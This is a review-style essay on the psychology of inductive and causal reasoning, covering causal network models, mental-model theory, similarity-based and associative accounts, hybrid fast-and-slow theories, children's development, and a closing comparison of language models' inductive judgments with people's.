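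Hagmayer and colleagues (2011) used a task closer to property generalization. In their study, large white molecules always killed cells and small gray ones never did, while small white and large gray ones each killed them half the time. People who had first learned that a genetic mutation made the molecules white judged small white molecules much more likely to kill a cell than large gray ones, although they had seen equal rates for both. The bias disappeared when the cause was atmospheric pressure, which people would expect to affect only a molecule's surface.

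The best evidence about argument strength itself comes from Sloman's work on explanations. People find "Hyundais have tariffs applied to them, therefore Porsches do" convincing because both are foreign cars. But learning that most buyers of Hyundais are 25 or younger makes people think it less likely that most buyers of Porsches are, even though the two kinds of car are as similar as before. Young people buy Hyundais because they are cheap, and Porsches are not. People must have considered why most Hyundai buyers are young, but they could do that without imagining anyone buying a car.

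A network can represent a mechanism as an extra variable. Clark Glymour and Patricia Cheng (1998) define $Y$ as the mechanism between $X$ and $Z$ if

$$P(Z \mid X) > P(Z \mid \text{not } X) \quad\text{but}\quad P(Z \mid X, Y) = P(Z \mid \text{not } X, Y)$$

In their example, British villages where more people were married had more field mice, because unmarried people kept more cats, and cats eat mice. Among villages with the same number of cats, marriage made no difference to the number of mice. On this definition, knowing a mechanism just means having a network with more arrows. This view fits Park and Sloman's finding that shared mechanisms change people's use of the Markov condition.

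In 2015, Johnson and Ahn tested it with familiar chains of events. In one, Carl studied, learned the material and got a perfect score. People agreed that each step caused the next and that studying caused the perfect score. In another, Brad drank a glass of wine, fell asleep and had a dream. People again accepted each link but denied that the wine caused the dream. The links in the two kinds of chain were equally strong, and the Markov condition held for the chains that people rejected. If each link had a causal power of 0.8 and there were no other causes, a network would give the first event a 0.64 chance of producing the last in both cases.

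Johnson and Ahn conclude that people store causal knowledge in clusters, or schemas. Studying, learning and scoring well belong to one schema, but wine and dreams belong to different ones, so people can't easily find a story that leads from wine to dreams. Baetu and Baker (2009) found that people do combine links when the materials are unfamiliar, presumably because they have no schemas for them.

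Participants in these experiments judged whether the wine caused the dream, which differs from judging how likely Brad was to dream. Someone could deny that the wine caused the dream and still think that a person who drinks wine in the evening will probably dream. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that people derive every causal judgment from a network, but it doesn't show that they would rate the corresponding inductive argument as weak.

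### Causes as sets of possibilities

Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Causal reasoning with mental models*, defend a theory in which people reason by listing possibilities. A causal statement means that some combinations of events can occur and others can't, and that the effect doesn't come before the cause:

| Cause | Effect | "Causes" | "Enables" | "Prevents" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
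| Present | Present | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Present | Absent | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Absent | Present | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| Absent | Absent | Possible | Possible | Possible |

People can work out all the possibilities if they make an effort, but at first they usually think of only one. For both "causes" and "enables", this is the possibility in which the cause and effect are both present, which would explain why people often confuse the two.

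In this theory, the basic meaning of a causal statement doesn't include a mechanism. Khemlani and colleagues argue that every explanation of how something works must eventually reach a step where one thing just causes another. People can use a mechanism they know to rule out possibilities, but they don't need one to understand the statement.

The theory predicts that people will distinguish causes from enabling conditions when they think carefully. In one experiment, 20 people read about flowers that never grow well without sunlight. In sunlight, they always grow well with a certain fertilizer and sometimes do without it. The fertilizer is the cause, and sunlight is the enabling condition. People had to say which was which, and they were right 85% of the time across scenarios like this. Khemlani and colleagues argue that probabilistic theories can't make this distinction, since both sunlight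 and fertilizer make growth more likely. But a network that stores the probability of growth for every combination of the two captures the difference, because that probability is zero without sunlight and above zero with sunlight but no fertilizer.

The theories disagree more clearly about exceptions. If a diet causes weight loss with probability 0.6, four in ten people who follow it may lose no weight, so one such person is hardly evidence against the claim. In the theory of possibilities, one such person refutes it. When Frosch and Johnson-Laird (2011) asked what would refute claims of this kind, every participant chose a single observation more often than not. But their example, "following this diet causes a person with this sort of metabolism to lose weight", sounds like a law, which may encourage people to treat it as having no exceptions.

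Ratings of argument strength are harder for the theory to explain. The students Rehder tested gave lower ratings when a mechanism worked often instead of always, and when the cause was less common. A list of what is possible and impossible doesn't predict how much lower the ratings should be. Khemlani and colleagues reply that people can attach numbers to possibilities or judge what happens in most of them. That would explain graded ratings, but it removes much of the difference between their theory and a probabilistic one.

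The theory also predicts errors that come from thinking only about what is true. In one experiment, people read that one of these statements is true and the other false: marrying Evelyn will cause Vivien to relax, and not marrying Evelyn will cause Vivien to relax. They also read that Vivien will marry Evelyn. Most people concluded that Vivien will relax. According to the theory, the second statement can be false only if Vivien doesn't marry and doesn't relax. Since Vivien does marry, the first statement must be the false one, so Vivien won't relax. Nobody gave this answer. But it depends on the theory's definition of "false". Someone who thinks the first statement is false because marriage has no effect on Vivien could reasonably say that it is impossible to know whether Vivien will relax, as a minority did.

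Briggs and Khemlani, in *A cognitively plausible algorithm for causal inference*, turned the theory into a computer program. For example, if habituation causes seriation and seriation prevents methylation, the program combines the possibilities for the two statements and looks for a relation between habituation and methylation. Fifty people solved 32 such problems by choosing a conclusion from menus. After the researchers adjusted two numbers to fit the answers, the best version of the program had a correlation of 0.75 with people's choices. The problems used invented conditions such as "kandersa disease", so people had no mechanism to imagine. The study shows which conclusion people draw from causal statements, but not how strongly they think the premises support it.

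### How much do people know about mechanisms?

Most people can't explain how everyday things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a flush toilet, then to explain in detail how one works, and then to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were much lower. This tendency to overestimate one's understanding, called the illusion of explanatory depth, is stronger for mechanisms than for other knowledge, such as countries' capitals, the plots of films or how to bake cookies.

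People therefore can't be simulating most mechanisms in detail, even if they feel able to. Johnson and Ahn suggest that people often store a rough outline, along with the belief that some mechanism fills the gaps. The outline may be enough for many arguments. For example, knowing that foxes eat rabbits and that food can carry disease helps someone judge whether foxes will catch a bacterium from rabbits, and they could imagine those two steps without knowing what happens in the fox's stomach. The illusion is a bigger problem for the claim that people get their probabilities by simulating, because whether the fox is infected depends on the steps they can't describe.

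Lance Rips (1984) doubted that people simulate mechanisms, for a related reason. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested that people use simulation to judge the chances of events as complicated as international conflicts, which no one could simulate in any detail. Rips thought that people apply rules instead. Rips and Dedre Gentner asked people how air temperature, evaporation and air pressure affect one another in a closed room containing a pan of water. People very often said that one variable changes a second and the second changes a third, but that the first doesn't change the third. Someone who simulated the whole room should have been consistent, even with mistaken ideas about physics. People who simulated one link at a time, as they seem to do with pulleys, might not notice the contradiction.

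### Could a calculation give the same answers?

The philosopher John Norton argues that a thought experiment is an argument in picturesque form. If so, the imagery may add nothing to the inference when people imagine a fox eating a rabbit. They may only be applying premises they already accept, that foxes eat rabbits and that food carries bacteria, to conclude that foxes will probably be infected.

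According to Lombrozo, one can always write out an argument that leads to the same conclusion as a simulation, but it doesn't follow that the person could have reached the conclusion that way. The philosopher Tamar Gendler holds that people have knowledge of the world which they can't put into words and can only use by imagining a situation. The experiment with the glasses supports Gendler's view, because people answered correctly with their hands even when they got the answer wrong by explicit reasoning.

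That reply works for tilting glasses because people have poured water thousands of times. It is less clear what unspoken knowledge they could use to judge whether a duck's enzyme is also found in geese. Most of what people know about such cases comes from what others have told them, and they can use that knowledge just as well in an explicit argument as in a simulation.

Ratings alone can't show whether people used a simulation or a calculation, because a calculation can always reach the same conclusion, as it does for the simulated outbreaks in the food-web model. The evidence about gears and pulleys is more informative because it includes response times, eye movements and interference from other tasks.

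Researchers have collected little evidence of this kind for inductive arguments. People took longer on diagnoses in Fernbach and Darlow's study, but they may have spent the extra time thinking of other causes. Timing people on arguments about longer food chains wouldn't settle the question either, since someone who multiplies probabilities also needs more time for each added step. A better test would have people rate the arguments while remembering either a visual pattern or a list of words. If they imagine the bacterium passing from animal to animal, remembering the pattern should interfere more than remembering the words, as it does when people reason about pulleys.

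## Is human inductive inference model-based in general?

The general thesis is that all inductive inference is model-based, even when the property is blank and people don't know its cause. This is much stronger than the claim that people use a cause when an experimenter has just told them about it. People can reason from a model without picturing anything, so the thesis could be true even if nobody imagines a bacterium passing from a rabbit to a fox.

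A high correlation between similarity and argument strength wouldn't refute the thesis, because animals that look alike often share causes too. It would be more damaging if people still judged by resemblance when they knew the relevant causes and had time to consider them. Half of the students in Rehder's first experiment seemed to do this. The thesis can therefore cover all induction only if judging by resemblance is itself a way of reasoning from a model.

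### Is similarity a clue to hidden causes?

Some psychologists believe that human inductive inference is generally model-based. Their view, often called the theory-theory, is that people have informal beliefs about the causes that give things their visible properties. *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2007), which defends a rival view, describes these beliefs as determining which things people treat as similar. According to the theory-theory, resemblance matters because it is evidence of a hidden common cause, such as shared ancestry.

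Suppose a person thinks there is a 0.5 chance that two unfamiliar animals have a recent common ancestor. If they do, each feature of one matches the other with probability 0.9, and if they don't, with probability 0.5. Each match multiplies the odds of a common ancestor by 0.9/0.5, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.1/0.5. After comparing four features, the person can work out how likely the animals are to match on a new one:

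| Features that match | Probability of a common ancestor | Probability that a new feature matches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Someone who only counted matching features would rank the pairs in the same order as someone who reasoned about ancestry. Their answers would differ if they learned for certain that the animals had a recent common ancestor. The person reasoning about ancestry should then say 0.9 however many features matched, while the person counting features has no reason to change their answer.

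People's judgments fall between these two patterns. In Rehder's third experiment, knowing whether an ant had the relevant cause greatly reduced the effect of similarity but didn't remove it. A defender of the thesis can attribute the remaining effect to another hidden cause, but an explanation this flexible predicts very little.

If people reason about hidden causes when they judge by similarity, as this view holds, then hurrying or distracting them should disrupt these judgments about as much as judgments based on known causes, unless hidden causes are easier to think about.

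### Can learned associations explain induction?

The opposite view is that people need only learn which things go together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, David Hume made the first serious attempt to develop this view into a theory of learning, in the 1730s. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland's version is a computer simulation of a neural network, based on an earlier one by David Rumelhart.

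The network learns facts about eight plants and animals. One set of input units stands for the items, such as canary and pine, and another for relations, such as "can". The output units stand for attributes. When the units for "canary" and "can" are on, the network should turn on "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Two layers of units between the inputs and outputs don't stand for anything in particular. The first, the representation layer, receives input only from the items. The second combines the first layer's pattern for the item with the relation.

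Each unit adds up the activations $a_i$ of the units that feed into it, multiplied by the connection weights $w_{ij}$, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_{ij} a_i}}$$

If two units with activations of 0.8 and 0.3 feed into the "fly" unit through weights of 2 and −1, its total input is 1.3 and its activation is 0.79. A canary can fly, so the correct value is 1. The training procedure, backpropagation, calculates how much each weight in the network contributed to the error and changes the weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many other facts.

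At the start, a canary is no more similar to a robin than to a rose in the network, because each has its own input unit. But canaries and robins share most of their attributes, so learning from errors changes their weights in the same directions, and they come to produce similar patterns in the representation layer. The network then generalizes a new property from one thing to others with similar patterns. Suppose that robins produce the pattern (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), canaries (0.8, 0.7, 0.2) and pines (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). If the network learns that robins have property X by strengthening each connection to X in proportion to the robin's activation, X will receive about 89% as much input for canaries as for robins, and about 23% as much for pines.

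This network resembles Sloman's feature-based model, except that it learns its own features and has relation units. Its second layer combines the item with the relation, so it can represent two animals as similar when the question is about what they can do and less similar when it is about what they have. A network of this kind could therefore learn to generalize behavior from tuna to whales and anatomy from bears to whales, without representing why those generalizations hold.

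Rogers and McClelland also apply their theory to events. A child who watches a cat approach a robin forms an expectation, however vague, and adjusts it when the robin flies away. This kind of learning is directional, from a situation to its outcome. The network's connections also run one way, from inputs to outputs, so it is unfair to describe it, as critics sometimes do, as spreading activation between associated categories without regard to direction.

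How quickly people learn is harder to explain with the network. Participants in the food-web experiments needed only seven cards to judge a new disease, and Rehder's students used a one-sentence explanation immediately. A network that changes its weights a little at a time would need many examples, unless it could already turn a description of a food web into predictions.

In a related reply, Lake and colleagues accept that the network discovers a hierarchy without any bias toward trees. Its internal patterns separate animals from plants, and then mammals from birds. But people also seem to have explicit structures, which they can change when someone tells them that a dolphin is a mammal, not a fish. A child who already has a tree of animals can use it to work out what "primate" refers to. Lake and colleagues also find it mysterious how knowledge spread over thousands of weights could turn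 into an explicit discovery, such as Mendeleev's periodic table.

Their own program looks for the graph $S$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i} \log P(f^{(i)} \mid S) - \beta \cdot (\text{number of connections in } S)$$

where $f^{(i)}$ records which items have feature $i$. With $\beta = 6$, the value they mostly used, the program adds a connection only if it makes the observed features at least $e^6$, or about 400, times more probable. From 102 features of 33 animals, this preference for few connections was enough to produce a structure much like the one found by an earlier program that considered trees and other ready-made forms.

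The reply is about what people know, not how they compute with it, and Lake and colleagues say their search procedure isn't meant to resemble anything in the mind. The reply also doesn't show that the network lacks a model. A network that correctly predicted the effects of every change to a food web would be hard to distinguish from a person who knew the food web. They would differ when the food web changed, because someone who represented the web explicitly could delete one arrow, whereas the network would have to adjust many weights that also store other facts.

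### How much can similarity explain?

Other researchers think psychologists gave up on similarity too soon, partly because early theories measured it crudely. In a conceptual space, each item is a point, each dimension is a quality such as size or brightness, and more similar items are closer together. A concept such as "red" is a region of the space.

Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces*, tested whether distance in a conceptual space predicts argument strength. Students arranged the names of 20 mammals on a screen so that similar ones were close together. They then rated the strength of 30 arguments about blank properties from 0 to 100, such as how strongly "zebras have property M4" follows from "cats have property M4". The analysis included 58 students and used a separate map for each.

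Strength fell steeply at first and then more slowly as distance increased. Using the average values of the two fitted numbers, the relation was

$$\text{strength} = 80\,e^{-2.65x}$$

where $x$ is the distance on a screen scaled to 1 by 1. This gives 61 for animals 0.1 apart, 21 for animals 0.5 apart and 6 for animals a full screen apart. Two further studies also supported the theory, one of them a preregistered replication with more participants and animals.

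These results support similarity more strongly than most earlier ones because each student's own map predicted that student's judgments. But the students knew nothing about property M4, so they had little besides similarity to base their judgments on. Distance, like other symmetric measures of similarity, can't explain causal asymmetry.

Sergey Blok, Daniel Osherson and Douglas Medin (2007) extended similarity to properties that people do have beliefs about. In their account, a person starts with the probability of the premise, the probability of the conclusion and the similarity $s$ of the two categories, which is between 0 and 1. The probability of the conclusion given the premise is then

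$$\Pr(C \mid P) = \Pr(C)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \left(\frac{1-s}{1+s}\right)^{1-\Pr(P)}$$

If the categories are identical, $\alpha$ is 0 and the conclusion becomes certain, whereas if they have nothing in common, $\alpha$ is 1 and the premise makes no difference. An unsurprising premise also makes little difference. If the conclusion has a prior probability of 0.3 and the similarity is 0.6, a premise with a prior probability of 0.9 raises the conclusion's probability only to 0.35, but one with a prior probability of 0.05 raises it to 0.72. This explains why learning that poodles can bite through barbed wire is better evidence that German shepherds can than learning that Dobermans can, even though Dobermans are more similar to German shepherds.

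The formula can produce causal asymmetry. If predators have a higher prior probability of having a disease than their prey, the argument from prey to predator is stronger than the reverse. However, people need to know something about food chains to arrive at those prior probabilities, and the formula still fails when the prey and the predator are very different. In the earlier food web, carrots had a prior probability of 0.1 and rabbits 0.145. If their similarity is 0.05, learning that carrots have the disease raises the probability for rabbits only to 0.17, compared with 0.55 in the food-web model. Blok and colleagues' account is a good theory of how similarity and prior belief combine, but it can't represent one thing infecting another.

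Defenders of similarity have also questioned some of the evidence for causal models. If people learn that high calcium makes a kind of rock soft, a hard rock without high calcium fits this causal link better than a hard rock with it. Researchers call people's preference for combinations that fit the coherence effect, and have often taken it as a sign of causal reasoning. Marchant and Chaigneau (2020), in *Modulating the coherence effect in causal-based processing*, point out that a small coherence effect could come from resemblance alone.

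In some similarity models, each missing feature multiplies an item's similarity to a typical example by a fixed number. Suppose that number is 0.4 and a typical rock is soft and high in calcium. A rock with both features scores 1, a rock with one scores 0.4 and a rock with neither scores 0.16. The second missing feature lowers the score much less than the first, so a rock with neither feature scores higher than it would if the two losses were equal. But it never scores higher than a rock with one feature. In a causal model it can, because rocks with neither feature may be more common than rocks with exactly one. If half the rocks have high calcium, and 70% of those are soft but only 10% of the others are, then 45% of rocks have neither feature and 20% have exactly one.

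Marchant and Chaigneau told 48 students about one such cause and effect. Half rated whether each item belonged to the category, and the rest rated whether it was to be expected given the causal link. The coherence effect was much larger in the expectation ratings, mainly because those students gave higher ratings to items with neither feature. The effect in the category ratings was small enough that resemblance could explain it.

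The students could therefore reason causally when the question required it, but may not have done so when asked only about membership. Rehder used the causal theory of membership to explain why causal links between features strengthen the generalization of blank properties. That account is less secure if people often judge membership by resemblance. However, this experiment also didn't explain the causal link, which may have made the link easy to ignore.

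### Do associations come to mind faster than causes?

A hybrid theory combines these views by proposing that associations influence people quickly and with little effort, while knowledge of causes and categories takes more time and attention to use. If so, hurrying or distracting people should change which kind of knowledge they rely on.

Patrick Shafto, John Coley and David Baldwin (2007) tested this with 64 students and 57 pairs of animals. Some pairs belonged to the same broad group but lived in different places, such as tigers and camels, and others shared only a habitat, such as tigers and parrots. Students rated from 1 to 7 how likely the second animal was to share the first one's gene or disease. Half had to answer as soon as possible after one second, and the others had to wait 15 seconds. For animals that shared only a habitat, the average ratings were:

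| Property | Fast answers | Delayed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 3.07 | 4.05 |
| Gene | 2.92 | 2.93 |

Students who answered quickly treated the disease like the gene, as if they hadn't considered that animals living together can infect each other. Time pressure did not affect ratings for related animals. This difference is hard to reconcile with the view that judging by similarity is just another form of causal reasoning.

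Shafto and colleagues concluded that people can retrieve biological categories more easily than ecological relations. Crisp-Bright and Feeney (2010), in *The Effects of Domain and Type of Knowledge on Category-Based Inductive Reasoning*, suspected that the results might instead reflect a stronger association between tigers and camels than between tigers and parrots. To test this, they chose pairs that other students had rated as about equally associated, such as carrots with rabbits and carrots with radishes. They then asked 40 people to judge inferences about diseases and cells, either quickly or after 10 seconds.

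Time pressure no longer affected causal arguments more than taxonomic ones. Strongly associated pairs received higher ratings than weakly associated ones (4.52 versus 3.98 on a nine-point scale). For diseases, association predicted fast judgments better than delayed ones, and beliefs about food chains and biological groups explained a further 10% of the variation in fast judgments and 26% in delayed ones. For cells, the figures were 17% and 44%.

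This supports the hybrid theory, but the association ratings also reflect causal knowledge. The students who rated how strongly carrots and rabbits go together were told to consider every kind of relation, including causal ones. Carrots probably remind people of rabbits because rabbits eat them. Separate answers about food chains barely correlated with the association ratings, but the researchers had chosen causal and taxonomic pairs to be equally associated, which would keep that correlation low. People making fast judgments about diseases may therefore have used a causal fact without its details.

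The direction of a causal link is one such detail. Crisp-Bright (2010), in *Knowledge Selection in Category-Based Inductive Reasoning*, compared arguments from food to the animal that eats it with arguments in reverse. In one experiment people answered quickly or after a delay. In another, 40 people had to remember the positions of four dots while they judged each argument. The dots formed either a straight line, which is easy to remember, or a scattered pattern. The average ratings for infections were:

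| Condition | From food to eater | From eater to food |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed answer | 4.78 | 4.10 |
| Fast answer | 4.44 | 4.77 |
| Easy pattern to remember | 5.01 | 3.49 |
| Hard pattern to remember | 3.49 | 3.29 |

Causal asymmetry disappeared both when people hurried and when they had a hard pattern to remember. It didn't appear for cells in any condition, as expected. Judging the direction of infection therefore seems to take effort. But the asymmetry disappeared in different ways in the two experiments. Time pressure mainly raised ratings for inferences from eater to food, while the memory task lowered ratings for inferences from food to eater. If people had fallen back on an association without a direction, their ratings should have changed in the same way in both experiments.

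The dots were a visual pattern, so remembering them might have stopped people from imagining the infection moving up the food chain. But no comparison group remembered words instead, so the result could equally have come from people having less attention to spare.

*The Engine of Thought Is a Hybrid* (Bright and Feeney, 2014) reports three experiments. They appear to overlap with those in the thesis and two conference papers, so these publications aren't independent replications. In the third experiment, people suggested their own conclusions. In the conference version, *Open-Ended Category-Based Induction* (Bright and Feeney, 2013), 23 students read that an animal or plant had an infection or a type of cell, and named one other category likely to share it. Other people then rated how strongly the two categories in each pair were associated.

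Students who had to remember a hard pattern suggested more strongly associated categories than students who had to remember an easy one (6.42 against 5.96 out of 9). They gave about two answers per ten questions that were connected by food, habitat or some other interaction, while the easy-pattern group gave about four. Both groups gave about eight biologically related answers per ten questions. Shafto, Coley and Baldwin's idea that biological categories are easier to retrieve fits these results better than Crisp-Bright and Feeney's claim that no kind of knowledge has an advantage. The results don't settle the disagreement, because each group had only 11 or 12 students and the two coders initially agreed on just 67% of the relations.

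Experts show a similar change. Bright and Feeney describe research in which composers and musicians drew on more specific relations than novices when judging arguments about music, but reasoned like novices under time pressure.

Evidence about the conjunction fallacy complicates the division between fast associative reasoning and slow causal reasoning. Feeney and Crisp told people that grain has property X and asked how likely mice, owls, or both mice and owls were to have it. Like the students who considered grain and hawks, people tended to rate "mice and owls" above owls alone, which can't be right. Crisp-Bright reports that remembering a pattern made this error more common. Few people rated "mice and owls" above mice alone, and remembering a pattern didn't increase that number.

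If a memory task prevented people from using causal knowledge, the error should have become rarer, because mentioning mice makes owls seem more likely only to someone who knows that owls eat mice. Crisp-Bright suggests that distracted people couldn't work out the missing link from grain to owls, but could still use it when the question mentioned mice. In separate experiments on pairs of events, Crisp and Feeney found that people made more conjunction errors when one event was a strong cause of the other, and that a memory task increased errors only for these strongly linked pairs. A familiar causal link can therefore influence people quickly, but overriding it seems to take effort.

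Judging similarity isn't always quick either. When Milton, Longmore and Wills asked people to sort items into groups however they liked, people sorted by overall similarity less often if they had less time or something else to remember, perhaps because comparing every feature takes effort. Feeney (2007) found that people with higher cognitive ability were more sensitive to the qualities of the evidence in arguments about categories, which we wouldn't expect if their judgments came from a simple associative process.

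The most defensible version of the hybrid theory is therefore that response time depends on how complex the inference is. People can quickly use a familiar link, causal or not, but they take longer to work out its direction, follow it through several steps or compare many features. If so, people could be using a rough model even when they answer quickly.

### Do children start with similarity?

In a study by Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman, preschool children learned that a brown squirrel had a hidden property. They more often expected the property in a gray squirrel than in a rabbit that looked like the brown squirrel. Children seemed to expect members of a kind to share properties that nobody can see. This suggests that children do not begin with resemblance and learn about causes and categories only later. If they did, adults might still fall back on similarity.

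Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher replied that the experimenter had called both animals "squirrel". If young children treat a name as one more feature, two animals with the same name are more similar, and the children don't need any idea of a hidden common nature.

Godwin and Fisher (2015), in *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, showed 57 children aged three to five pictures of familiar things without naming them, such as two birds that looked different and a bat that looked like one of them. Children heard that the first bird had "fisp cells inside" and chose which of the other two had them as well. If children expected kinds to share hidden properties from the start, even the youngest should have ignored appearance, but they didn't. Appearance didn't seem to be all that mattered either, since no age group preferred the lookalike.

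A second experiment used names again. For some children the names referred to kinds, such as "bird", and for others to appearance, such as "brown". Only the appearance words affected the three-year-olds' choices, which suggests that children that age don't treat a shared word mainly as a sign of a shared kind.

Comparing causal structures seems to develop later still. Rett, Goldwater and Walker (2025), in *Reasoning about similar causal structures among mechanical systems*, showed 128 children aged four to seven machines with three lights and asked which two machines were most alike. In some machines each light turned on the next, while in others one light turned on the other two, or two lights turned on the third. Correct matches rose from 58% at age four to 79% at age seven when the children could use the timing of the lights. Another 128 children had to rely instead on what happened after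 someone interfered with a machine, and only the eight- and nine-year-olds matched the structures.

Children of four or five can figure out how a single machine works, so these results don't mean that causal reasoning itself develops late. *Don't Throw the Associative Baby Out with the Bayesian Bathwater* suggests that the hybrid theory may also apply to children, because five- and six-year-olds reasoned more associatively about past events when the task demanded more of them. The order in which abilities develop is weak evidence about how adults reason, since adults may rarely use a strategy they developed first.

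### What can language models tell us?

Psychologists can use language models to test how far the statistics of text can reproduce human judgments. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) had 120 people choose the stronger argument in pairs drawn from a set of 792 about mammals, birds and vehicles. They compared these choices, and ratings from a second experiment, with the answers of two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 did poorly, but GPT-4 reproduced every effect they tested, including typicality and diversity, except that it did not judge an argument weaker when an irrelevant premise was added. These arguments used blank properties. On several causal arguments, GPT-4's answers followed overall similarity.

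That result describes a model from early 2023, and later models have reasoned better about causes. Hanna Dettki, Brenden Lake and colleagues (2025) asked people and four language models, all since replaced by newer ones, about networks in which two causes share an effect. GPT-3.5's answers often made no sense. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini often followed the rules of causal networks more closely than people did, partly because they were less prone to assume that everything in the network goes together. A model that is better than people at explaining away imitates them less well, so a model's overall ability doesn't show how well it describes human reasoning.

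One study compared 170,000 written reasoning traces from 17 AI models with 54 traces of people thinking aloud. People more often broke a problem into nested parts and checked their own progress, while models tended to reason forward one step at a time. The difference was greatest for loosely defined problems. However, both written and spoken traces may not match the process that produced the answer.

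Even if a program's ratings matched people's perfectly, the match wouldn't show how either arrived at them. Someone who copied every forecast a weather service made would be as accurate as the service without knowing anything about the atmosphere. Text contains the conclusions of many people who knew that foxes eat rabbits, so a program trained on it could reproduce their judgments by learning which conclusions usually follow which premises. But it could also have learned something like a food web to predict the text better. Training on associations doesn't rule that out, either for this program or for Rogers and McClelland's network.

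People's judgments about genes also fit a family tree and the similarity-coverage model about equally well. Researchers can learn more by describing an invented food web, reversing one arrow and checking whether exactly the right judgments change. They can also alter a program's internal activity directly and see whether its answers change as if an arrow had been reversed. With people, they must use less direct methods, such as limiting them to one second per answer or having them remember a pattern of dots while they answer.
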